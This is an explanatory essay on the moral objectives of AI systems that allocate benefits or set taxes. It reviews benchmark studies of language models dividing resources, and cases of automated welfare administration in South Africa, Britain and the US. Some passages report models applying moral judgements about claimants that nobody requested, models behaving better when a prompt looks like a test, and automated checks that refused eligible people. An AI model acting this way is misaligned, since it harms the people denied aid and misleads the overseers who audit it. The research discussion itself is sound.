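# Moral objectives for AI systems that redistribute wealth: whether to set them and how to specify them

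## What an AI that steers redistribution does, and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments redistribute wealth when they tax some people and give money or services to others. Some AI systems now help by estimating how a tax change would affect household incomes, others check whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, and a few experimental ones search for a whole tax schedule. Any such system ends up favouring some people's gains over others'. Whether its designers should give it an explicit moral objective, and how they could specify one, are questions for economics, moral philosophy and AI safety research.

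For example, a town might have $1,200 a month to give to three households, and an AI system must divide it. Ana lives alone on $800 a month. The Bensons, two adults and two children, have $2,000. Carl lives alone on $1,400, but he spends $1,000 of that on care for a disability.

Which household is poorest depends on what one counts. Ana has the lowest household income. The Bensons have the lowest income per person, at $500 each. Carl has the least left per person after care costs, at $400. Here are four divisions, each of which somebody could defend:

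| How the system divides the money | Ana | The Bensons | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount to each household | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| The same amount to each person | $200 | $800 | $200 |
| Raise the lowest household income first | $900 | $0 | $300 |
| Raise the lowest income per person after care costs first | $0 | $880 | $320 |

A dollar that goes to the Bensons can't go to Ana or Carl. If the system gives each household the same amount, it puts Ana's last $100 ahead of another $100 for Carl, because it could have moved that money to him. This is true even if nobody intended it. An official might defend the equal split by saying that each household has the same claim on the town, without taking a view on who would benefit most. That is a serious position in ethics, but the split still ranks the households, as anyone who thinks Carl's need is greater will notice. Holding the money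 back also ranks people, since it puts the town's taxpayers ahead of all three households.

### The terms

An objective is the quantity or ranking that people tell or train an AI system to pursue. "Raise the lowest household income as far as the budget allows" is an objective, and it produces the third row of the table. Changing "household income" to "income per person after care costs" reduces Ana's payment from $900 to nothing.

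The change there was in the measure of welfare. Welfare means how well a person's life goes, on whatever measure the designer has chosen, such as income, health or satisfaction with life.

A social welfare function is a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one score, which a person or a machine can use to rank policies. The simplest formula is a sum, but a sum of dollars gives the town's four divisions the same score, because each hands out $1,200. (Utilitarians, who rank policies by the sum of people's welfare, do not have this problem if an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.) Scoring each division by the lowest income per person after care costs gives $600, $600, $500 and $720, in the order of the table. There are many other formulas, and people have long disagreed about which to use.

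A welfare weight is how much a small gain to a given person counts in the objective, compared with the same gain to someone else. Suppose a dollar to Carl has a weight of 2 and a dollar to Ana has a weight of 1. Moving $100 from Ana to Carl then changes the score by 2 × 100 − 1 × 100 = +100. If paperwork costs $30, Carl receives $70 and the change is 2 × 70 − 100 = +40, so the transfer is still worth making. It stops being worth making only when half the money is lost. A designer who sets the weights therefore also decides how much waste to accept to help the recipient. With fixed weights, the system would keep taking from Ana until she had nothing left, so economists usually let a person's weight fall as that person becomes better off.

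The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all shares are equal, to about 1, when one person has everything. The calculation adds up the gaps between everyone's incomes, counting each pair in both directions, and scales the total by the number of people (n) and the mean income:

Gini = (sum of all the gaps) ÷ (2 × n² × mean income)

If four people have incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, the six gaps between them, in thousands, are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10. These add up to 100, or 200 when each gap is counted in both directions. The mean income is 25, so the Gini coefficient is 200 ÷ (2 × 4² × 25) = 0.25. If the richest person gives $5,000 to the poorest, the coefficient falls to 0.175. If the richest instead gives the $5,000 to the second richest, it still falls, to 0.225, although the two poorest people gain nothing. If all four had $10,000, it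 would be zero. A system whose only objective was a low Gini coefficient would therefore count that last outcome as a success, even though three people would be poorer and no one richer. This is one reason to use the coefficient to describe a society but be wary of it as a goal.

The marginal tax rate is the share of the next dollar of income that goes to tax. Under a tax of 20% on income up to $30,000 and 40% above that, someone who earns $40,000 pays $10,000, a quarter of their income, but their marginal rate is 40%, and this is the rate that matters when they decide whether to work an extra day. Benefits that shrink as income rises have the same effect as a tax. A worker who pays 20% in tax and also loses 50 cents of benefits for each extra dollar earned keeps only 30 cents of that dollar, which is an effective marginal rate of 70%.

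### Adviser, administrator, optimiser

AI systems can play three roles in a decision like the town's. An adviser proposes options or works out their effects, and people choose. An administrator applies a rule that people wrote. An optimiser searches for the policy that scores best on an objective. Advisers and administrators are in use in 2026. As far as is publicly known, optimisers of taxes and transfers exist only in simulation.

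The RAND Budget Model is a modest example of an AI adviser. It uses AI to break down US federal spending and tax policy, and aims to show the economic effects of every line in the budget, as the economist Jeffrey Wenger explained on 27 February 2026 in the research organisation's podcast *Breaking Down the Federal Budget*. The British counterpart is PolicyEngine, whose microsimulation tools apply tax and benefit rules to a sample of households and add up the results. The Nuffield Foundation's *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* reports that government and think tanks of differing politics already use these tools, and describes a funded project to combine them with AI.

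An adviser can influence a decision without recommending anything. If the town's system reports only household incomes, officials who read its output won't learn that Carl has $400 to live on. Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer, advise and act through language. They can advise less formally, since anyone drafting a budget can ask one for a proposal. The model will usually propose how to divide the money even if the person hasn't said how to weigh Ana against Carl.

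Administrators work on a much larger scale, and South Africa has the clearest example. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, launched in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about $23) to people with no income and no other grant. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases made an automated system's decision final. The system checked bank accounts and government databases, which needs no machine learning. The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), about 16 million people received the grant at the start, but only 5.6 million did by 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new process, though the totals do not separate rightful refusals from wrongful ones.

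Many refusals were probably wrong. People had written the rule, "no income", but the system tested it partly by looking for any deposit in the applicant's bank account. An applicant could therefore fail because of a short-term loan or money held for someone else. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. An administrator has no moral objective of its own, yet the choice of how to measure income helped determine who went without, which is an uncomfortable lesson for designers.

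Other administrators have the narrower job of flagging cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that flags possible problems in food assistance cases. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes the financial pressure behind such purchases. Most states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs themselves, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. Kevin Thompson, a financial executive whom Blake quotes, warns that stricter checks could also save states money by deterring people who qualify. This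 is only a prediction, but states do have the incentive he describes.

Australia plans to go further and have an algorithm determine disability funding. Weisenberger's critical account, *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026), reports that the algorithm had not yet been validated and that the country's medical products regulator had not yet approved it.

The best-known optimiser is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce described in the journal *Science Advances* in 2022. They built it with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The part of the simulation that sets taxes, called the planner, tries tax schedules on simulated workers and adjusts them to raise its score. Salesforce states explicitly that people give the system its goal. The company also claims that AI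 does better at designing optimal tax policy, but this can be true only relative to the goal the system was given and the simulated economy in which it was tested.

The roles can overlap. Salesforce expects officials to use the AI Economist to aid their own judgement, which would make it an optimiser serving as an adviser. The number of people who review the system's choice before households are paid probably matters most. If the town's objective leaves out care costs, an official who reads the proposal may notice the effect on Carl and change the proposal. If the same system pays households directly, Carl has to discover the problem himself and complain.

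### The 2026 proposals to share AI wealth

The question is pressing in 2026 because American politicians have begun to propose raising very large sums from AI companies, and somebody would have to divide the money. The largest proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 18 June, would create a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that takes half the stock of the biggest AI companies. A House bill of 6 August would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write, to pay for jobs. Neither bill would have an AI decide who gets what.

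The Sanders bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. At current valuations the fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. It is less certain that the fund would have the cash for these payments, because it could not sell its shares and would have to rely on company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, as reported in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

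The token tax bill, formally the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to two House committees when it was introduced. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever raises more. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund work in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

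Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would tax digital advertising, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Part of the revenue would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

These bills reflect quite different views of who should gain. Sanders's dividend pays everybody the same amount. The token tax favours people who need work and can do it. Kelly's unemployment benefit rises with past earnings, so at the 75% minimum someone who lost a job paying $2,000 a week would get $1,500 and someone who lost one paying $600 would get $450. If Carl has no job to lose, he gets Sanders's dividend but not Kelly's unemployment benefit.

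None of this is close to law. In September neither Senate bill had a co-sponsor, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies might challenge the Sanders plan as unconstitutional. It also found no evidence, as of July, that AI had caused widespread disruption to the labour market. The case for preparing anyway rests largely on the tax base. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so a shift of income from wages to capital would shrink public budgets just as more people came to need public support. Ramzanali has publicly backed the token tax, but the worry does not depend on his preferred remedy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that long-term income support for much of the workforce may become necessary,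 and OpenAI has suggested its own version of a public wealth fund.

All three bills would put people in charge: seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, an office in the Department of Labor, and a council of experts. They might still want administrators to determine who qualifies. An equal payment to every resident needs little checking, but a benefit for displaced workers requires finding out who lost a job and what it paid. Agencies already use machines for that kind of work.

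## What language models do when no distributive objective is given

Before deciding whether to write an objective, designers should find out what a language model does without one, for example how it would divide the town's $1,200 among Ana, the Bensons and Carl. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by giving models work, money or goods to hand out. The results are less clear than the papers' abstracts suggest. Most of the tests used models that are now at least a year old, and some of the tests probably measured the effect of the question's layout as much as any leaning in the model.

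### Twenty models as mayor

The test that covers the most models is set in a simulated town. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told each of 20 language models that it was the mayor and had work to assign. The work was maths problems and factual questions, and the 12 residents were smaller language models of unequal ability. In each round the mayor picked a resident to attempt a task. The resident earned a commission whether or not the answer was right, so the researchers treated each task received as a gain in welfare.

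They built 63 streams of 50 tasks, grouped so that the same residents tended to do well throughout a stream. A mayor who kept picking those residents would get more correct answers for the computing cost, but the others would earn little. The score multiplies equality by output:

Score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

The Gini coefficient here measures how unevenly the mayor spread the tasks. Return on investment is the reward for correct answers divided by the computing cost. Multiplying the two sets an exchange rate between equality and output that nobody disclosed to the mayors. For comparison, the researchers ran simple rules that need no language model.

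| Who assigns the tasks | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: only residents with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 (6th) | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
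| Grok 4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Hunyuan-TurboS ranked second to fourth. GPT-5 High and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, although both were near the top of Arena, a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes. Shi and colleagues conclude that general ability is a poor predictor of skill at allocating welfare, and that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation".

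The simple rules' results cast doubt on both conclusions. Picking at random outscored 15 of the 20 models. The efficiency-only rule outscored all of them with a Gini coefficient of 0.75, which is as unequal as a town where three residents share all the work equally and the other nine get none. The fewest-tasks rule also outscored every model, and it beat Grok 4 on both equality and output. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model gave up equality for output, because it may have lost some of both.

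"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word for what the researchers measured, because they use it to mean favouring output, not the sum of people's welfare. The residents of this town don't benefit from higher output, since they earn their commission even for a wrong answer. If a commission is worth the same to whoever earns it, total welfare doesn't depend on who gets the tasks, but if a resident's first commission is worth more than the tenth, spreading the tasks out increases total welfare. The models also weren't especially good at maximising output. Hunyuan-TurboS had the highest return of the 20, at 69, while the efficiency-only rule reached 122.

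Some of the inequality probably came from misjudging who was productive. Each mayor started with a table of the residents' results on standard tests and then saw how they actually performed. When Grok 4 was mayor, the number of tasks a resident received correlated at 0.88 with the initial table and only 0.26 with the resident's actual returns. For GPT-4.1, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.79. Continuing to rely on outdated test results is a mistake, and it would be odd to call it a moral view.

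Tasks are also a doubtful stand-in for welfare, because no resident was poor or ill and anyone given a job had to do it. The results may therefore apply more to sharing out shifts or contracts than to paying benefits. In addition, the mayors had instructions to assign work "fairly and efficiently" and saw the Gini coefficient and the return after each assignment, so the experiment shows how models interpret a vague objective, not quite how they act without one.

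The researchers then changed the prompt to limit the mayor's reasoning to one short sentence, and the Gini coefficient rose in eight of the nine models they tried. They took this as a sign that models become more utilitarian when they think less, but the return rose in only five of the nine. With Hunyuan-TurboS, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while the return fell from 69 to 47, so the town became less equal and less productive. An engineer who caps the length of answers to save money could unintentionally change who gets the work.

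Shi and colleagues also tried threats, rewards and moral appeals on ten models. A threat of dismissal raised equality by 0.08 on average, and so did a promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. The return fell by about 6 points under the threat and 7 under the promise. In Claude Sonnet 4, the threat raised equality from 0.48 to 0.70, a bigger change than the gap between the first and last models on the leaderboard. Appeals to justice and to the team's shared values raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to consequences than to moral argument. However, the threat and the promise both opened with the order "You must be fair", which the moral appeals left out. That order might account for the whole difference, and they did not test it alone.

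### Two national budgets from a blank page

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion). Each model produced six budgets per country, or 48 in all. The prompt gave the total, a short description of the country's problems and a form with 72 budget lines in 12 areas, but set no distributive goal.

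The models gave pensions about 15% of the money, while the real share is 40 to 45%. They gave housing and employment more than governments do. The last column of this table, calculated from the form, shows what each area would get if every line received the same amount.

| Area | Average of the four models | Approximate real share | Same amount on all 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15% | 40–45% | 7% |
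| Health | 19% | 25–30% | 15% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 10% |
| Housing | 9% | 1–3% | 10% |
| Children and family | 6% | 8–10% | 8% |

For housing and employment, the models' allocations were much closer to the last column than to real budgets. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8% in both countries, close to the 7% that an even spread would produce. The form had five lines for pensions and eleven for health, which may have influenced the allocations. The number of lines can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6% and stayed between 24% and 26% in all six runs.

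Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. This is plausible, but the Spanish prompt itself mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28%. A model could have written much the same budget by responding to those details rather than by reflecting years of newspaper articles.

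Taken literally, the average Spanish proposal would cut pension spending by more than 60%, from at least $156 billion to about $60 billion. It is very unlikely that this reflects a moral leaning against pensioners. The prompt listed no existing commitments, whereas a real finance ministry starts with pensions that people have already earned and can decide freely about only part of the budget. The models probably saw the real figures in training, but failing to apply them is different from rejecting older people's claims.

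The comparison is also a little unfair because the models' form included education, justice and the environment, which the quoted real shares do not list. Spending on those areas leaves less for pensions, but it can't explain the whole gap. If the extra areas took a quarter of the budget, a pension share of 40 to 45% would shrink to 30 to 34%, still about twice what the models allocated. A real budget is also not a moral standard. Someone who thinks Spain spends too little on housing could welcome part of the change.

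A better test would show the model the current budget and ask where it would put an extra $1 billion, or what it would cut to save that amount. If it still favoured housing over pensions, that would be much stronger evidence of a leaning. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose adding real spending data to the prompt as a next step.

The differences between models are harder to attribute to the prompt, since all four received the same one for each country. In Spain, using Claude's budget instead of GPT-4o's would move about $69 billion into pensions. Some models also varied widely between runs. DeepSeek gave health in Spain between 7% and 24% of the budget across its six runs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for Spain as for Germany, although the two prompts described different problems. An official would need to know all this before reading a model's first draft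 of a budget.

### Models and people on the same problems

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with people's, which helps show whether a model's default is unusual. The models received the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier experiment, ten questions each. In a typical question, four pirates share ten pieces of treasure. The respondent plays one of the pirates and says whether their own share is acceptable. The main comparison covered Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-27B, DeepSeek-70B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra.

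The models matched the corresponding person's answer 55 to 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, had the highest rate at 67%, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the group, matched 61%. The models and people agreed most often when a share was very large or very small, which is also when people agree most with each other.

Most of the models were stricter than people. They usually accepted envy-free divisions, in which the respondent valued nobody else's share above their own, but they rejected many shares that met a looser standard. When respondents could see everybody's share, people accepted 86% of a set of these looser divisions, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. The wording of the question could also shift people's and models' answers in opposite directions. People judged 73% of shares fair when asked if the share was acceptable, but only 31% when the researchers offered a swap and counted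 a refusal as approval. For DeepSeek-R1, the same change raised the figure from 25% to 46%.

Han and colleagues point out that a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist when the goods can't be split, so a system that insists on one may block a deal that everybody would have accepted. This risk matters most for an AI system that bargains on a household's behalf. The study is less relevant to a planner, because the models judged their own shares and nobody in the story was needier or more deserving than anyone else.

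*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) put models in the planner's position, although the models it tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are now old. In one problem, only one division left everyone equally satisfied. About 33% of people chose it, but GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 runs and the other models never did. When the models were instead asked to pick the fairest division from a list, GPT-4o and Claude chose that division more than 80% of the time.

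It seems these two models could recognise an equal division but had trouble finding one. Their explanations describe giving out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely ends in equality. Gemini and Llama almost never picked an equal division even from a list, so trouble finding one doesn't explain their choices. An auditor who had asked only for proposals would have wrongly concluded that the first two models tolerate inequality as Gemini and Llama do.

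Unlike these experiments, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) told the models why people needed help. It tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models read appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, then rated them, ranked them or divided $10,000 among them. The stated cause of the need had roughly ten times as much effect as the claimant's race or gender. The models favoured people whose trouble had an outside cause over people who seemed to have caused it themselves. In one set of appeals for rent money, for example, the tenant had lost a job because of weak sales, had quit to look for something better, or had been fired for missing shifts because of drinking.

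This moral view is common among voters, but nobody had asked the models to apply it. Lukk takes no position on whether they should. An agency whose rules base payments on need alone would have good reason to object.

The effects of race were small. Models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. When models divided $10,000 among claimants whose appeals differed only in the name, the racial gap was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the appeals also told different stories, which made the purpose of the test less obvious. This fits other evidence that models behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

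Results differ again in economic games, where the model itself has something to gain or lose. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. When given no instructions about what to value, the models answered standard choice tasks as if they valued another player's money about as much as their own. In games with a partner, they gave the partner's money almost no weight. They gave inequality almost no weight in either setting.

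Written priorities changed this greatly. On a scale from −1 (seek inequality) to 1 (avoid it), models told to care only about one extreme came within 0.02 of the target in the games. Models barely distinguished between finer instructions. Profiles meant to put a weight of 0.33 or 0.50 on money produced averages of 0.47 and 0.48. A written objective can clearly move these models, but may not do so by the intended amount.

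Two smaller results concern punishment and guilt. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, let GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 pay to punish someone who had divided 30 points unfairly. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped at a split of 16 to 14 and stayed high for more unequal splits, and the models were generally less sensitive to the cost. Asking for a report of emotions raised the rate of punishment overall. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated that Gemma-7B's aversion to having more than another player (0.54) was slightly stronger than its aversion to having less (0.45), the reverse of the usual human pattern. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model in one bargaining game.

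### Measuring a model's defaults

Since the format matters this much, designers have to test the exact model they plan to use, on the kind of request it will receive. Published rankings go out of date quickly, and the mayor and budget experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

A default is easiest to compare with a written objective when it is expressed as a welfare weight. In the town, a tester could ask the model to choose between $100 for Ana and $90 for Carl, and then keep lowering Carl's amount until the model switches to Ana. A switch at $50 implies a weight of 2 for Carl against 1 for Ana. The tester can then check how well that number holds up:

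1. Write the request as an official would, without mentioning fairness or efficiency. Run it with and without facts such as Carl's care costs or existing commitments, to separate a leaning from missing information.
2. Vary the wording. Change the names, the order of the households and the number of budget lines, and replace "fair" with "acceptable". Ask for an open proposal in some runs and a choice from a list in others. Mix in unrelated differences so that the request doesn't look like a test.
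3. Vary the stakes, from $1,200 to $1.2 billion, and from a small top-up to a household's entire income.
4. Vary the role. The model can be an adviser, the official who decides, or one of the recipients. Hosseini and Khanna found that becoming a recipient changed the models' divisions, sometimes in their own favour and sometimes against it, while people's answers did not change significantly.
5. Ask for a one-sentence answer, then for full reasoning.
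6. Repeat every version. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so the average of six runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points. With 100 runs it would be about 0.6.
7. Run an equal split, a random split and a neediest-first rule on the same cases, and report them next to the model.

If the weight on Carl stays near 2 however the request is worded, the model has a default that the town can accept or overrule. If the weight ranges from 0.5 to 5 depending on the wording, whoever writes the request is choosing the weight, probably without knowing it.

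## Whether to write a moral objective into the system

A town that has measured its model's default can keep or replace it. The town has roughly four options, which differ mainly in who weighs Ana against Carl.

| Choice | What the town does | Who weighs Ana against Carl |
|---|---|---|
| No distributive objective | Asks a model for a fair division and uses the answer | Nobody in particular, since the answer depends on the model's training and the wording of the request |
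| A menu | Has the system score several divisions on several measures, then lets councillors pick | The councillors, though someone else may have picked the measures |
| An explicit objective | Adopts a formula and has the system find the division that scores best | The council, in advance |
| Values learned from data | Trains the system on past grants or on residents' answers to questions | The people behind the data, and whoever chose the data |

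An optimiser needs an objective, because reinforcement learning works by increasing a numerical score. If the town buys an optimiser without choosing that score, the vendor will choose it.

For a decision that councillors make once a year, the menu is probably the best choice. But a lot depends on which measures are on it. Here is the town's menu with three:

| Division | Lowest household income | Lowest income per person after care costs | Smallest payment per person |
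|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount to each household | $1,200 | $600 | $100 |
| The same amount to each person | $1,000 | $600 | $200 |
| Raise the lowest household income first | $1,700 | $500 | $0 |
| Raise the lowest income per person after care costs first | $800 | $720 | $0 |

The equal payment per person scores best of the four options on the measure in the last column. Without that column, a well-designed program would drop this option, because the equal payment per household does as well on one of the other two measures and better on the other. Whoever picks the columns can therefore remove an option before the councillors see it. Menus also don't suit large numbers of small decisions. Councillors can choose a tax schedule from a menu, but they can't decide several million grant applications that way.

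Learning values from data is attractive when people can judge particular cases but can't state a formula. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their behavior. But past decisions include mistakes. If the town's officials never recorded care costs, a system trained on their grants will learn to ignore the cost of Carl's care. Someone also has to decide whose decisions go into the data, which is much the same as deciding whose values should count.

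### The weights already in a tax schedule

The main argument for writing an objective down is that tax policy implies moral values even if nobody states them. Suppose a government could raise the tax rate on high earners slightly, so that they would pay $100 more if they didn't change their behavior. Some would work less or report less income, so the treasury would gain only $75, which it could give to low earners. If officials decline, they value $75 for low earners no more than $100 for high earners. The welfare weight on low earners is then at most 100 ÷ 75, or about 1.33 times the weight on high earners. If the officials also decline to cut the rate, which would give high earners $100 and cost low earners $75, the weight must be at least 1.33. Leaving the rate alone therefore implies a weight of about 1.33.

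The calculation depends on the estimate of how people respond to the tax. If the treasury would gain only $50, the same tax rate implies a weight of 2. Real tax schedules also result from bargaining and habit, so the implied weight describes the policy and may not match what any legislator believes.

A system told only to make the economy as productive as possible still has a moral objective. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that maximising total consumption means adopting a social welfare function that counts a dollar the same whoever spends it. Market prices can't determine which objective to choose. *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019) argues that prices carry useful information about what people want but leave out anything that nobody trades, and that correcting them requires a political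 choice about which values to apply.

A written objective also lets people check and dispute the system's decisions. If the town has published a weight of 2 for Carl, an auditor can recalculate his payment and a resident can argue that the weight should be 3. Without a published weight, the auditor has to infer it from the system's behaviour.

Writing down the welfare weight may not always be wise. Legislators who would never agree on a weight can often agree on a tax rate, each for their own reasons, and forcing them to state the weight could wreck the agreement. This is a good reason not to demand a formula behind every budget, but a weaker reason to leave the objective out of an AI system, because a system that optimises will use some formula whether or not the legislators have agreed on one.

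### The operator's goals and society's

A written objective needs an author, and Korinek and Balwit explain why relying on the system's operator, the obvious candidate, may not be enough. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. The model succeeds but also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark keeps using it after he finds out. The model is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned because it harms everyone else.

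A benefits agency could easily be in Mark's position. If a state buys a system to lower its error rate in food assistance, the system might do this partly by deterring people who qualify. The agency would get the lower error rate it paid for, but some families would go without food. Better engineering wouldn't help, because the fault is in the goal the system was given.

Finding out what society wants is harder than asking an agency. Korinek and Balwit write that, ideally, society could rank every possible choice, and a socially aligned system would follow that ranking. But people disagree, and no voting method can reliably turn their disagreements into one consistent ranking, so Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial one. Society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. They define a system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the part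 of the ranking on which there is general agreement.

In the town, nearly everyone would prefer any of the four divisions to giving the whole $1,200 to the mayor's cousin. A system that avoided that outcome would meet the definition, but the definition wouldn't help it choose among the four. A menu makes most sense here, since the system can discard what almost everybody rejects and let people choose from the rest. If the decision can't wait for them, a public authority has to choose, and it needs some right to do so. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants and there is no democratic process to correct the mistake.

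### Automation and officials' discretion

Some philosophers think that if a legitimate authority has written the rule, having a machine apply it would make people freer. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) starts from Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which a person is dominated if someone else can interfere with their choices at will. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

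An official with discretion over benefits has a little of the master's power. If a clerk can decide whether to add $100 to Carl's payment, Carl has a reason to be polite to the clerk. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system removes this reason because it has no will or moods and applies the same criteria to everyone, so people can find out what they qualify for and plan around it. They conclude that anyone who supports the rule of law on these grounds should support automation too.

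An obvious reply is that the machine only passes on the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this about some systems, such as a bank's loan algorithm that serves the bank's interests. They think a public system can avoid the problem if the people's representatives put it in place, if citizens can contest its decisions, and if it weighs only factors that everyone can accept. South Africa's 2022 grant regulations would have trouble meeting the second condition, since they made the automated decision final in many cases. The third condition is difficult for any distributive objective to meet. For example, Ana may accept that Carl's care costs are relevant and still reject a weight of 2.

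Other philosophers think domination consists of unequal status, which automation does less to reduce. A machine that faithfully applied the law of a caste society would remove officials' discretion but leave the castes in place. Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation still helps equality, because a machine can't interpret a rule in bad faith for its own ends. This seems right, but it supports automating good rules and does little to show which rules are good.

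Sparks and Jayaram also admit to some unease about whom people can blame when a machine makes the decision. A person who is refused help by an official can blame the official, who will feel it. People can criticise a machine but can't sensibly resent it, and its designers can often claim that they didn't foresee the result. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure whether a democratic community needs blame or can manage with criticism alone. If it needs blame, an explicit objective has an advantage over learned values, because a named public body approved the objective's weights and has to answer for them.

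### An AI that reduces inequality

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, are more worried about systems that work. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who described how modern states replace tradition with whatever means are most calculable and efficient for a given end. To see where this could lead, they imagine a country that broadly agrees on reducing economic inequality and hands the job to an AI system. They concede that such agreement is very unlikely. The scheme would work like this:

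1. Policymakers write the goal, which combines measures of income and wealth inequality such as the Gini coefficient. They add a safeguard, perhaps maximin, so that the system doesn't make everyone equal by making everyone poor.
2. They decide what the system may change, including what to tax, at what rates, and with which exemptions and credits.
3. They give it detailed data on people's incomes, wealth, attitudes and behaviour.
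4. The system tries different tax policies on the population, watches how people respond, and keeps revising the policy.

Unlike the AI Economist, this system would experiment on real taxpayers and put the results into effect itself. Mökander and Schroeder don't recommend it. They think the technical obstacles could be overcome, although even Sweden doesn't yet have the national data system this would require. Privacy law is another obstacle. In the Netherlands, a welfare fraud detection system called SyRI linked personal data from several sources in a way that breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

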